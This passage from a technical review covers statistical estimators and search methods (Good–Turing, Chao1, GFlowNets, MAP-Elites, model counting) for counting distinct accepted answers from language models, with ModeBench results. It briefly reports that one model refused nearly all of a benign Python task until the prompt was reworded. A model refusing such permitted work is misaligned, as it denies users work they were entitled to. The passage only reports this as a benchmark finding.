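$$\hat U_{\text{smooth}}(t) = -\sum_{i\ge1}(-t)^i\,P(L\ge i)\,f_i.$$

Stopping at any fixed term can leave a large error, but the error tends to switch between too high and too low as the stopping point moves, so averaging cancels much of it. One of the paper's recommended settings makes $L$ a binomial variable, which turns the formula into an older estimator that Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used in the 1970s to study Shakespeare's vocabulary. For the oil example with $t=2$, that setting keeps 70% of the singleton term and 26% of the doubleton term and removes the Saudi Arabia term:

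| Further draws | Good–Toulmin | Smoothed | Expected under the assumed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | – | 1.03 |
| 15 | 0 | – | 2.94 |
| 30 | −258 | 2.1 | 5.47 |

(For five draws, Vipulanandan and colleagues report a forecast of 1.00, which is only the first term of the series.) Smoothing removes the absurd result, but the forecast is still less than half the expected number. Fifteen answers are too few to forecast over more than a handful of draws.

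### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Orlitsky and colleagues also worked out how much a larger sample helps. They measure the error relative to $tn$, the largest number of new modes that $tn$ draws could possibly show, and consider the distribution for which the estimator does worst. For their best setting, the mean squared error on this scale is at most a constant times $n^{-\log_3(1+2/t)}$. Ignoring the constant, a first sample of 1,000 draws gives these typical errors:

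| Further draws | Typical error, as a share of the further draws |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 11% |
| 4,000 | 28% |
| 7,000 | 45% |

Always guessing that half of the further draws will be new modes gives an error of at most 50% of those draws, so the guarantee is nearly worthless by 7,000 draws. A proof shows that no other estimator can do fundamentally better. The furthest reliable forecast is a multiple of the sample size $n$ that grows only in proportion to $\log n$, and the natural logarithm is about 7 for a sample of 1,000. This limit describes the worst case, and forecasts for a particular model may stay reliable further ahead.

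Going further requires an assumption about how the probabilities of rare modes decline. Eriksson follows earlier work in assuming a power law, under which the number of modes found grows as a fixed power of the sample size. He estimates that power by $f_1/k$, which is 3/6 = 0.5 in the oil example. The forecast for 1,500 further draws is then $6(\sqrt{101}-1) \approx 54$ new meanings, although the assumed population has only 21 left. Fifteen answers are far too few for this method, but the example shows how a long-range forecast can depend mostly on its assumption.

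### How many draws a total needs

If every mode has a probability of at least $1/K$, there can be at most $K$ modes, and the total can then be estimated. With $K$ = 10,000 equally likely modes, a plain count needs about 23,000 draws to come within 1,000 of the total, and about 92,000 to have a good chance of finding every mode.

Valiant and Valiant (2017), in *Estimating the Unseen*, showed that a number of draws on the order of $K/\log K$ is enough to estimate the total to within a fixed fraction of $K$, and that no method can manage with substantially fewer. Their method estimates how many unseen modes fall in each range of probability, where Good–Turing estimates only their combined probability. Wu and Yang then found how the requirement depends on the accuracy wanted. An error of at most $\varepsilon K$ takes on the order of

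$$\frac{K}{\log K}\,\log^2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

draws. For $K$ = 10,000 and an error of 1,000 modes, their constants for very large $K$ suggest that the minimum lies somewhere between 400 and 2,300 draws. That would be at least a tenfold saving over the plain count.

The error in these results is a fraction of $K$, not of the true total. An estimate that is off by up to 1,000 modes is useful if a prompt has 8,000 modes but useless if it has 18. Lowering the minimum probability to catch rarer modes also raises $K$, and the number of draws needed rises almost in proportion to $K$. Most studies of language models take 5 to 100 draws per prompt, so at best they can estimate the number of fairly common modes.

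### Counting meanings from ten answers

McCabe and colleagues applied the coverage-based count to language models to estimate what they call semantic alphabet size, the total number of distinct meanings a model would give in reply to a prompt. The formula fails in two situations that are common with small samples. It returns the observed count if there are no singletons, and it divides by zero if every answer is a singleton.

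Their hybrid estimator therefore adds a second count based on how similar the answers are. It treats the answers as points in a network and links each pair more strongly the more likely they are to entail each other. This gives a soft count of clusters, $\sum_i \max(0, 1-\lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the network's normalized Laplacian matrix. The hybrid uses the larger of the two counts, or the soft count alone if every answer is a singleton.

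They tested the hybrid with five models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Since the true number of meanings is unknown, they used the hybrid to correct the semantic entropy of ten answers and compared the result with the semantic entropy of 100 answers. The hybrid had the lowest error for all 20 combinations of model and question set. Questions in one set, POTATO, have up to 722 acceptable kinds of answer. The mean squared error for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on this set fell from 1.71 without correction to 0.94 with the coverage correction alone and 0.71 with the hybrid.

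This is good evidence that ten answers understate variety and that the correction helps. It is weaker evidence about the count itself, because entropy depends mainly on the common meanings.

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, tested the count directly. Their estimator, SHADE, uses doubletons as well as singletons to estimate coverage and a different soft count from the network. It averages the two counts when coverage is high and leans toward the larger one when coverage is low. They drew 100 answers to each question, estimated the number of meanings from a smaller subsample, and compared the estimate with the figure from all 100. The average errors, in meanings per question, were:

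| Answers used | Plain count | Coverage-based count | SHADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 3.66 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 3.01 |
| 25 | 2.66 | 2.50 | 2.05 |
| 50 | 1.54 | 1.43 | 1.14 |

Excluding ties, SHADE came closer than the plain count on 74% of the questions. With five answers, its error was about a third smaller than the plain count's, but it was still off by almost three meanings on average. The reference of 100 answers also misses rare meanings, so these errors measure how well the methods predict the number of meanings found in 100 draws, not the total number.

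Both papers are mainly about detecting wrong answers, on the theory that a model that gives many different answers is probably unsure. A better count didn't always help with this. With ten answers, the ordinary entropy of the observed groups detected errors slightly better than SHADE. The counts in both papers include wrong answers, as semantic entropy does.

### How many theorems does a model know?

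The largest application comes from Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They asked nine models to name 20 mathematical theorems, and repeated the request 30,000 times per model. A program checked each name against Wikipedia, MathSciNet and ProofWiki, and treated two names as the same theorem if they led to the same page. The smoothed Good–Turing forecast, which is the smoothed formula above, then estimated how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many answers. In a separate test, the models invented a job they might find appealing, 1,000 times each. That test had no verifier, and similar jobs counted as one. Some of the results were:

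| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Jobs seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 344 | 1,487 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 131 | 560 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 409 | 1,680 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 233 | 1,093 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 133 | 543 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 3 | 10 |

The estimates change some of the rankings. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but more of GPT-4o's theorems were rare, so GPT-4o's estimated total is higher.

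To check the method, the study hid part of each model's answers and forecast how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The forecasts were accurate when the hidden part was one, two or three times as large as the visible part, but the totals in the table use a factor of 100. The theory of Orlitsky and colleagues offers useful guarantees only for factors up to the order of the natural logarithm of the sample size. Each model gave up to 600,000 names, and the natural logarithm of 600,000 is about 13, so a factor of 100 is well outside that range.

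Li and colleagues chose a factor of 100 because the estimates stop growing at around 80. The formula produces this levelling off for any data, so it isn't evidence that the models were running out of theorems. The study uses only the first few frequency counts, typically eight. With eight, the formula multiplies the number of singletons by 7.6 at a factor of 80 and by 7.7 at a factor of 100, and the multiplier can never exceed 8. The weights on the other counts level off in the same way. The estimated totals are better read as forecasts for a moderately larger sample than as the number of theorems a model can produce.

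Asking for 20 theorems at once causes a further problem. A model usually avoids repeating itself, so the names in a list are not independent draws. Eriksson recommends treating the whole set as the unit of sampling. He shows that the Good–Toulmin forecast still works if the sets are limited in size and independent of each other, but putting a reliable margin of error on it remains an open problem.

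### What a collapsed policy hides

By these estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet knows 201 theorems, about a sixth as many as Mistral 7B, a much smaller and older model. That is very unlikely. The estimate is probably low because Claude 3.7 Sonnet tends to list the same famous theorems each time. The estimates also rose when the study used clearer instructions, asked for 20 theorems instead of 10, or sampled at a higher temperature, none of which changes how much mathematics a model knows. The formulas therefore estimate what a policy would go on to produce under one prompt and one set of sampling settings.

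The invented jobs show the same limit more clearly. Almost any job was acceptable, so the number of accepted modes was enormous. But Gemini 1.5 Flash named only three different jobs in 1,000 attempts, and the estimated total was ten.

This can happen even with a very large sample. *The Rest is Silence* (Moss, Hajič and colleagues, 2025) applied Chao1 to a database of musical sources in nearly 3,000 libraries and archives. The database names 48,524 composers, and the estimate for the total is at least 78,432. When the sample is limited to the ten largest institutions, which hold works by 20,778 of the composers, the estimate is only 32,989. That is lower than the number already in the full database, because composers whose works survive only in smaller collections do not appear in the ten largest. Chao1 can miss accepted answers in the same way when a policy almost never produces them.

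Suppose a prompt has 18 accepted lunches, and training leaves a policy that gives one of them 99.9% of the time and shares the remaining 0.1% among the other 17. In 82% of samples of 200 draws, every answer is the common lunch. Such a sample has no singletons, so the estimated missing mass is zero, the coverage-based count and Chao1 are both one, and the smoothed forecast is zero new lunches. The forecast is nearly right, since another 200 draws would add only 0.2 lunches on average, but the two counts underestimate the number of lunches the verifier accepts by a factor of 18. Drawing more answers from the same policy would reveal this slowly, since a second lunch would take about 1,000 draws on average to appear.

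Strong models can already be in this position. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1.16 distinct colourings in eight answers, so all eight were identical on at least 84% of the colouring problems. For each of those problems, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero and the Chao1 estimate is one colouring. Tests on problems with known answer sets show how far such estimates can fall below the true number.

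## Searching for accepted answers that sampling misses

The policy that gives one lunch 99.9% of the time would need about 58,500 draws, on average, to show all 18 lunches. A search can be much faster because, after finding each accepted answer, it forbids everything equivalent to that answer under the rule of sameness before looking for another. If we could make the policy skip every forbidden lunch, 18 draws would be enough. The restriction has to affect what the policy writes, because discarding repeats afterward saves no draws.

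Each new answer still has to pass the original reward function and differ from the answers already found. If both checks are correct, finding ten such answers proves that the reward function accepts at least ten modes, whichever model or prompt produced them. Failing to find an eleventh does not prove that there are only ten unless the search is complete, meaning that it is certain to find an accepted answer if one exists. Some solvers can guarantee this, but none of the methods below can.

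The estimators in the previous section don't work on the results of such a search. Every mode appears exactly once by design, so the Good–Turing formula would put the missing mass at 100% even if the search had found everything. The order in which the search finds answers can also affect the total, as in the greedy count of molecules. Each order still gives a lower bound on how many accepted answers can all differ from each other, so one can repeat the search and keep the highest count.

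Verifier errors do more damage here than in ordinary sampling. In the earlier programming example, the verifier accepted 18 correct modes and 40 wrong ones, but the wrong ones made up only 0.2% of accepted answers. A search that looks for a new mode after each find could return all 58, so someone needs to check the results by hand.

### Asking for a different answer

The simplest way to search is to ask the model for a new answer. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting several solutions to a problem. Parallel sampling runs the same prompt several times. Enumeration prompts the model for several different solutions in one reply. Iterative prompting gets one solution at a time and shows the model its earlier solutions.

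They tested five Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Parallel sampling and iterative prompting aimed for five solutions per problem, while the enumeration prompt let the model choose the number. Each problem has only one correct final answer, so the useful variety was in the working. To measure it, they reduced each solution to arithmetic steps, such as 9 × 2 = 18, and calculated what share of all the steps in a set were distinct. The results for two of the models were:

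| Model | Method | Solutions returned | Average accuracy | Distinct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Parallel | 4.23 | 91% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Enumeration | 2.81 | 90% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Iterative | 4.87 | 91% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Parallel | 4.90 | 94% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Enumeration | 3.58 | 92% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Iterative | 4.96 | 73% | 59.3% |

Parallel sampling had the lowest share of distinct steps for all five models. Enumeration leads partly because its sets are smaller, since five copies of one solution would score 20% and two copies 50%. Iterative prompting returned about as many solutions as parallel sampling, so comparing those two is fairer. The measure also counts wrong solutions, and some of the 14-billion-parameter model's new steps under iterative prompting were presumably mistakes. A search with a verifier would discard wrong solutions, so lower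 accuracy would mainly increase the compute it needs. The experiment didn't measure how many approaches the models found, since two solutions can take the same approach with different steps.

The request should specify what counts as different. For instance, *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) replaces a general request for a different response with a task-specific one, such as a request for a different problem-solving strategy.

 

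The follow-up prompt in *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) rules out superficial rewording and requires the model to keep every constraint from the original request. For the lunches, the prompt could require a new set of ingredients, so that the model can't comply by only changing quantities, such as adding ten grams of rice.

When a model is asked for a list of answers, it starts to repeat itself or write worse answers as the list grows. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods with up to 512 responses per prompt. Asking for lists of a carefully tuned length often beat the other existing methods, but it worked poorly for long answers such as stories, because few of them fit in one list. Starting a new list doesn't solve this, because separate lists tend to overlap.

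Their own method has the model name the decisions that shape an answer, such as a story's setting and main character. The model lists options for one decision, a random-number generator picks one, and the model then lists options for the next decision given that pick. Five decisions with four options each allow 4⁵ = 1,024 plans, far more than a model could list at once. On open-ended chat prompts with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, about 55 responses from this method were as varied as 256 from lists. When the model picked the options instead of the random-number generator, the variety score fell from 10.6 to 5.3 because the model favoured options near the middle of the list.

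These are Vendi scores, so we can learn little from them about rare modes. They also cover only responses that scored above 95% of the same model's average quality under ordinary sampling, so the threshold varies by model. To count accepted modes, we would need to apply one fixed threshold to all the responses and group those that pass.

### Keeping an archive

MAP-Elites, an algorithm from evolutionary computation, searches for good answers of many kinds at once. Its user chooses a few features and divides their possible values into a grid. For the lunches, the features could be the main source of protein (eggs, lentils, fish or tofu) and the number of ingredients (two, three or four), which gives 12 cells. The search then repeats four steps:

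1. Pick a stored answer at random and change it slightly.
2. Score the new answer.
3. Work out which cell it belongs to.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it beats the answer already there.

An egg lunch is never compared with a lentil lunch, so one very good recipe can't replace all the others in the archive. The usual measure of success is the number of archive cells that hold accepted answers.

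With 12 cells, the number of filled cells can't exceed 12 even if the verifier accepts 18 lunches, because two lunches with the same protein and number of ingredients share a cell. A finer grid raises this limit but can split a mode across cells. If total weight were a feature, a small and a large portion of the same lunch could fill two cells, although PantryPlan's rule treats them as one mode. The number of filled cells is a lower bound on the number of modes only if all answers in a mode belong to the same cell. It is safer to use the grid only to guide the search, log every accepted answer, and group the answers afterwards under the original rule.

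Empty cells are hard to interpret. The search may have missed a four-ingredient fish lunch, or the cupboard may contain no fish.

An archive can also hold prompts. *One Model, Many Modes* describes a search for new prompts that lead a model to answers unlike those from the prompts already stored. This could help when small edits to an answer rarely produce another valid one, as with mathematical proofs.

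### Crossing low-scoring gaps

Searches that make small changes can get stuck. Suppose a search always accepts a change that raises the score, and accepts a drop of $d$ points with probability $e^{-d/T}$. The temperature $T$ controls how much the score matters, and is separate from a language model's sampling temperature. If the only path from one good answer to another includes a step that lowers the score by 10 points, a search at $T=1$ accepts that step about once in 22,000 tries. At $T=8$ it accepts the step 29% of the time, but it also leaves good answers more often.

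Tempered sampling runs several linked searches, called chains, at different temperatures. From time to time it proposes that two neighbouring chains swap their current answers, and accepts with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \exp\left[\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{cold}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{hot}}}\right)(r_{\text{hot}}-r_{\text{cold}})\right]\right),$$

where $r$ is the score of each chain's answer. If the hot chain has the better answer, the swap always happens. If its answer is two points worse and the temperatures are 1 and 2, the swap happens 37% of the time. The cold chain can therefore receive a good answer from across a gap that it would almost never cross alone.

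*Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) used this method to steer an image generator. One task was to draw a requested number of objects. On the harder prompts, the average counting error was 1.73 with four linked chains and 2.46 with the best of four separate chains. Linking the chains did not help on the easier prompts. Both methods used 1,000 reward evaluations in total. The experiment measured how well the images met the request and did not count different layouts, so it is only indirect evidence that tempering finds more modes.

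To count accepted answers, we should collect them from all the chains, because a mode may appear only briefly in a hot one. Tempering also needs a graded score. If the verifier only marks programs correct or incorrect, a program with one small bug scores the same as nonsense, so the score can't guide the chains toward a correct program. We could instead guide the search with the share of tests passed, and still use the verifier to determine which programs to count.

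### How GFlowNets work

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to build objects step by step so that each finished object $x$ appears in proportion to its reward:

$$P(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} R(x').$$

*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, which treats the building process as a flow through a network. The flow is like water in pipes, where each junction is a partly built object and each pipe is a possible next step. The flow into a junction must equal the flow out, and the flow that reaches a finished object must equal its reward. At each junction, the policy chooses a pipe with probability equal to that pipe's share of the outgoing flow. Training adjusts a neural network's estimates of the flows until they balance.

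The flows account for the fact that the same object can be built in many orders. A two-ingredient lunch can be built in two orders and a three-ingredient lunch in six. If each order had a probability proportional to the reward, the larger lunch would appear three times as often as an equally good smaller one. In a GFlowNet, the six orders share the reward of the one lunch they produce.

In theory, the total flow $Z$ could give the count directly. If every accepted object has a reward of 1 and the rest have rewards of almost 0, $Z$ is close to the number of accepted objects. For the triangle, a reward of 0.001 for each of the 21 wrong assignments makes $Z$ = 6.021. But a learned $Z$ is reliable only if training has covered the accepted objects. Small rewards also add up in large spaces. Among $10^{16}$ molecules, a reward of 0.001 for each rejected one could add about $10^{13}$ to $Z$.

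### What the molecule counts show

Counting modes became a standard way to compare these samplers after Bengio and colleagues tested their GFlowNet on drug-like molecules. Each molecule had up to eight building blocks, and the reward came from a model that predicted how strongly the molecule would bind to a protein. A molecule counted as a new mode if it scored above 7 and was not too similar to any mode already counted. The GFlowNet found over 500 modes, while MARS, a search method based on Markov chains, found fewer than 100.

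They also counted scaffolds, the ring systems and connecting chains at the core of a molecule. The GFlowNet found more than 1,500 scaffolds with scores above 8, while MARS again found fewer than 100. The GFlowNet's count was three times its earlier one, despite the stricter score threshold, because molecules now counted as the same only if they shared a scaffold.

*Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (Shen, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) used a smaller space of about 34 million molecules. After 10,000 rounds, standard training had found 140 modes, and a version with three changes had found 867. The changes were extra training on the best molecules found so far, a network that takes account of where each step leads, and more flow through fragments that high-scoring molecules share.

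Both runs used the same reward function and the same set of possible molecules, so the number of accepted modes was also the same and only the search had improved. An estimate of 140 for the total would have missed at least 84% of the modes, and the count of 867 doesn't by itself show whether the search found nearly all of them or a small fraction.

A larger count on the same task with the same budget is good evidence of a better search. It is weaker evidence about the final policy, which may no longer produce some of the answers counted during training. A large count also doesn't mean that more sampling would reveal the rest. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single GFlowNet often misses modes and that extra samples tend to repeat known ones, and it proposes training several policies that divide the space between them.

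### Checking the distribution itself

A GFlowNet has a stated target, so researchers can check how closely its samples match that target. In *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives*, Chen, Drapeau and colleagues (2026) show why a mode count can't replace this check. In one of their tasks, a standard method found no modes, although its probabilities ranked objects almost perfectly by reward (rank correlation 0.998). Their modified version found 499 modes on average, but its correlation was lower, at 0.862, and both of its figures varied widely between runs.

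A more direct check is the total variation distance between the policy $P$ and the target $P^*$:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-P^*(x)|.$$

The distance is 0 if the two distributions match exactly and 1 if they have no objects in common. The uneven colouring policy can produce all six colourings, but its distance from an equal split is 0.73. If the target gives every accepted answer the same probability, a policy that never produces a tenth of them must have a distance of at least 0.1. A small distance therefore means that the policy can be missing only a small share of the accepted answers, which can't be established by counting the answers found.

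Niu, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training*, calculated this distance exactly on grids with up to about two million cells. For a task with roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ possible network structures, they had to estimate it from 32 random batches of 128 structures. Such a sample could easily miss a small, isolated group of good structures. They also note that searching harder for high rewards can help find modes without improving the match to the target.

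Shen and colleagues used a check that needs less computation. On spaces small enough to score in full, they compared the average reward of the policy's samples with the average under the target. On one task with about a million DNA sequences, the policy's average levelled off at 78% of the target's under standard training, so the policy was still producing too many low-scoring sequences. A policy can match the target average and still have the wrong distribution, so passing this check doesn't confirm that training succeeded.

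The training loss is less useful as a check. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) proves that a small loss keeps the policy close to its target, but the guarantee depends on how well training covered the space. A policy could have a low loss on everything sampled in training and still miss a distant group of good answers.

### When to stop

Many searches stop after a long run without a new mode. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 300 failures in a row would suggest, with about 95% confidence, that the chance was below 1%. This bound applies only to the search in use, and another prompt or another way of changing answers might find a new mode immediately.

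The chance of finding a new mode can also change suddenly. *GFlowState* (2026) follows a GFlowNet on a small grid with four modes, one near each corner. The policy first learned the mode closest to its starting point, then found a second after about 4,500 training rounds and the last two after about 5,000. Stopping the search after 2,000 rounds without a new mode would probably have left it with only one.

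Running two different searches helps show what each one misses. If one finds 12 modes and the other finds 10, with 8 in common, they have found 14 in total. If the searches were independent and all modes were equally easy to find, the estimated number of modes would be 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Real searches tend to miss the same difficult modes, which makes this estimate too low, but a small overlap is still a clear sign that more modes remain. It makes sense to set a budget in advance, divide it among different kinds of search, and report when the last new mode appeared.

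### Comparing searches fairly

A comparison should give each search the same number of reward evaluations, including those spent on rejected answers, repeats and hot chains. Oh and colleagues did this when they compared four linked chains with four separate ones. A single chain would have used only a quarter as many evaluations, so some of the linked chains' improvement over it could have come from the extra evaluations.

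A search can't find more accepted answers than it makes draws, so with 100 draws and 1,000 accepted answers, the highest possible coverage is 10%. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the number of answers found by the number of draws or the number of accepted answers, whichever is smaller. A search that found 80 answers in those 100 draws would score 80% instead of 8%. The correction makes searches with few draws easier to judge, but it requires knowing how many accepted answers there are.

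Methods that use the same number of evaluations can take different amounts of computing time. Iterative prompting has to process all the earlier answers each time, and the random-choice method of Geng and colleagues needs several rounds of listing before it writes anything. In the 2021 molecule experiments, one rival method could generate only about 1,000 molecules in the computing time that the others used for a million. The number of evaluations matters most when each one is a laboratory test, but computing time is usually the better basis for comparison when the verifier is quick to run.

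## What problems with known answer sets reveal about sampled counts

For some problems, we can work out exactly how many answers the reward function accepts without sampling a model. The acceptance rule must consist of conditions a program can analyse, such as "no two joined vertices share a colour", so this works for puzzles, timetables and some code but not for stories. Comparing the usual estimates with these exact counts shows how many answers the estimates miss.

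### Counting every answer with a solver

d'Aliberti and colleagues print one of ModeBench's colouring prompts in full. The graph has six vertices, with lines joining 1–2, 1–3, 3–5, 3–6, 4–6 and 5–6. The prompt gives vertices 1, 4 and 6 the colours 2, 1 and 2, and the model has to colour vertices 2, 3 and 5. With three colours, there are 3³ = 27 ways to fill the blanks. Each blank vertex has a neighbour of colour 2, which leaves colours 1 and 3. Vertices 3 and 5 are neighbours, so one of them must be 1 and the other 3, while vertex 2 can be either. That gives four accepted answers: 113, 131, 313 and 331.

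For larger problems, a SAT solver can find every answer. It takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that there are none. To list every answer, we run the solver to find one, add a condition that forbids it, and run the solver again. On the colouring prompt, the solver would return four answers and then prove that no fifth exists, so we would know the count is complete.

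To count modes, we forbid the whole mode at once, as in the searches of the previous section. For PantryPlan, the new condition would rule out a set of ingredients, whatever their quantities.

### Approximate model counting

Listing answers one at a time is impractical when there are billions. Approximate model counting estimates how many solutions a logical formula has without listing them all (a "model" here is a solution). ApproxMC, a widely used program from *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013), splits the solutions at random into cells of roughly equal size, counts the solutions in one cell, and multiplies by the number of cells.

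Random parity conditions split the solutions. Each condition requires an odd (or an even) number of the true-or-false variables in a random subset to be true. Any given solution satisfies a condition with probability 1/2, and whether one solution satisfies it is independent of whether another does. Each condition therefore removes about half of the solutions, and $m$ conditions divide them into $2^m$ cells.

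In the colouring example, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ mean that vertices 2, 3 and 5 have colour 3. The four accepted answers are those in which exactly one of $b$ and $c$ is true. If the random condition is "an odd number of $a$ and $b$ are true", only 131 and 313 remain, and doubling that count gives the correct total of four. Each of the eight subsets of $a$, $b$ and $c$ has an odd and an even condition, which makes 16 possible conditions. Twelve of them leave two answers and give an estimate of 4, two leave all four and give 8, and two leave none and give 0. A single try is therefore right 75% of the time, and the median of nine independent tries is right 99.5% of the time.

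Fourteen conditions would split about a million solutions into 16,384 cells of about 60 each. If the chosen cell held 61, the estimate would be 61 × 16,384 ≈ 999,000.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, state the guarantee. If $N$ is the true number and $\hat N$ the estimate, then

$$\Pr\left[\frac{N}{1+\varepsilon} \le \hat N \le (1+\varepsilon)N\right] \ge 1-\delta,$$

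where the user chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$ and the permitted chance of failure $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and 1,000 true solutions, the estimate should fall between 556 and 1,800. A tighter tolerance requires the program to count larger cells, of up to about 72 solutions for $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and 1,300 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If the whole problem has fewer solutions than this limit, the program just returns the exact number, as it would for any of the lunch prompts. A smaller $\delta$ only takes more tries.

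The program can also count combinations of only the variables we select, which is useful for counting modes. For PantryPlan, we would select the variables that record whether the meal uses each ingredient and leave out the quantities.

The guarantee limits the error in both directions, but a sample from a policy can never give an upper bound on the number of accepted answers. They differ because every solution has the same chance of landing in the counted cell, even one that a language model would almost never write.

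The main practical limit is computing time. *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (2015) points out that the parity conditions tend to make problems hard to solve. When counting the solutions in a cell takes too long, checking that it contains at least one still gives a lower bound. *On Lower Bounding Minimal Model Count* (2024) shows that if a problem still has a solution after $s$ random conditions in each of several trials, it has at least $2^{s-\alpha}$ solutions with high confidence, where $\alpha$ is a safety margin. Ten conditions and a margin of 2 would give a lower bound of 256 solutions.

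Bugs are another risk. Tan and colleagues produced a machine-checked proof of the guarantee and a program that checks individual runs, and in doing so found an unreported bug in the underlying solver and a slight bias in ApproxMC's random bits. Even a "known" answer set is therefore worth checking with a second program.

### How ModeBench labels its answers

ModeBench has five tasks, each with five difficulty levels and 128 test prompts per level. Its verifiers compute the label for an answer's mode while checking the answer. The Python verifier, for example, runs the model's function on four numbers, checks that each result is a proper divisor, and uses the list of results as the label. The table gives the number of known modes per prompt at the easiest level.

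| Task | What the model writes | What makes two answers different | Known modes, average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for the blank vertices | A different colour on any vertex | 6.3 (4–12) |
| Countdown | An expression that reaches a target from given numbers | A different calculation, ignoring the order of terms in a sum or product | 4.5 (2–8) |
| Python factors | A function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | A different list of divisors | 229 (16–1,512) |
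| MathIR | A sequence of operations that solves an equation | Different intermediate equations | 5 (all prompts) |
| PantryPlan | Ingredients and weights for a meal | A different set of ingredients | 18.2 (8–40) |

Only some of these counts are certain to be complete. The Python count is exact because it is a product. For example, one prompt uses 18, 82, 91 and 93, which have 4, 2, 2 and 2 divisors other than 1 and themselves, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible lists. A colouring prompt at this level has only 27 possible answers, so anyone can check them all.

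d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that the lists for other tasks may leave out answers that the verifier accepts. Their printed MathIR example shows how easily this can happen. The equation is $x/2 - 9 = -1$, and the model chooses up to four operations from a menu of six. Adding 9 and then doubling solves it, as does doubling and then adding 18. Longer routes work too, such as doubling and then adding 9 twice. By the printed rules at least nine routes are valid, but the benchmark's list has five. Measured against such a list, a model appears to cover more of the accepted answers than it really does.

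### What 512 draws find

d'Aliberti and colleagues gave the first three levels to seven hosted models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and took eight answers per prompt. On the four tasks other than Python, every model solved at least 97% of the prompts at each level. Yet the effective number of modes, averaged over tasks and levels, ranged from only 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average covers 13 of the 15 combinations of task and level. It probably leaves out the two harder Python levels, which have the largest answer sets, because Claude Opus 5 refused nearly all of those prompts.

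They then drew 512 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol for each of 32 prompts per task and level. The average numbers of distinct modes for three of the tasks were:

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Known modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 2.53 | 2.63 | 1.72 | About 6 at Level 1 |
| MathIR | 1.91 | 1.00 | 0.97 | At least 5 |
| Python factors | 3.75 | 1.44 | 1.34 | 222, 336 and 355 |

On PantryPlan, the model produced between 4.9 and 6.9 of about 16 or 17 known lunches, depending on the level. On Python, it produced less than 2% of the known lists at Level 1 and less than 0.5% at Levels 2 and 3.

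The last 256 draws added little. They raised the count by 0.6 to 0.7 lunches on PantryPlan, by 0.14 to 0.27 colourings, and by almost nothing on the two harder levels of Python and MathIR. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, give a simple bound that explains why such curves flatten. If $h$ common modes have a total probability of $\alpha$, then $n$ draws show on average at most

$$h + n(1-\alpha)$$

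distinct modes. With three common modes at a combined 99.9%, a thousand draws show at most four on average, whether the remaining 0.1% covers two modes or two million.

Some of the concentration comes from the prompts. The MathIR prompts include guidance about the order of operations. With neutral wording, eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol contained about 0.87 more distinct routes on average at Levels 2 and 3. A different Python prompt cut Claude Opus 5's refusals from 1,024 to 3 at Level 3 and raised its accuracy from zero to 99.7%, but it reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 56% to 19%. A count of zero under one prompt can therefore provide almost no evidence about what a model can produce.

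The Python result also depends on a very strict rule for when two answers count as the same. If we treat 2 and 9 as the same answer for 18, because each determines the other, the 32 lists in the example reduce to two. Under the benchmark's rule, a program that always returns the smallest divisor counts as different from one that always returns the largest, but so do programs that switch between the two for no particular reason. Few users would want all 32 lists, so missing 98% of the lists matters less than missing ten of 16 lunches.

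### How the estimators would have done

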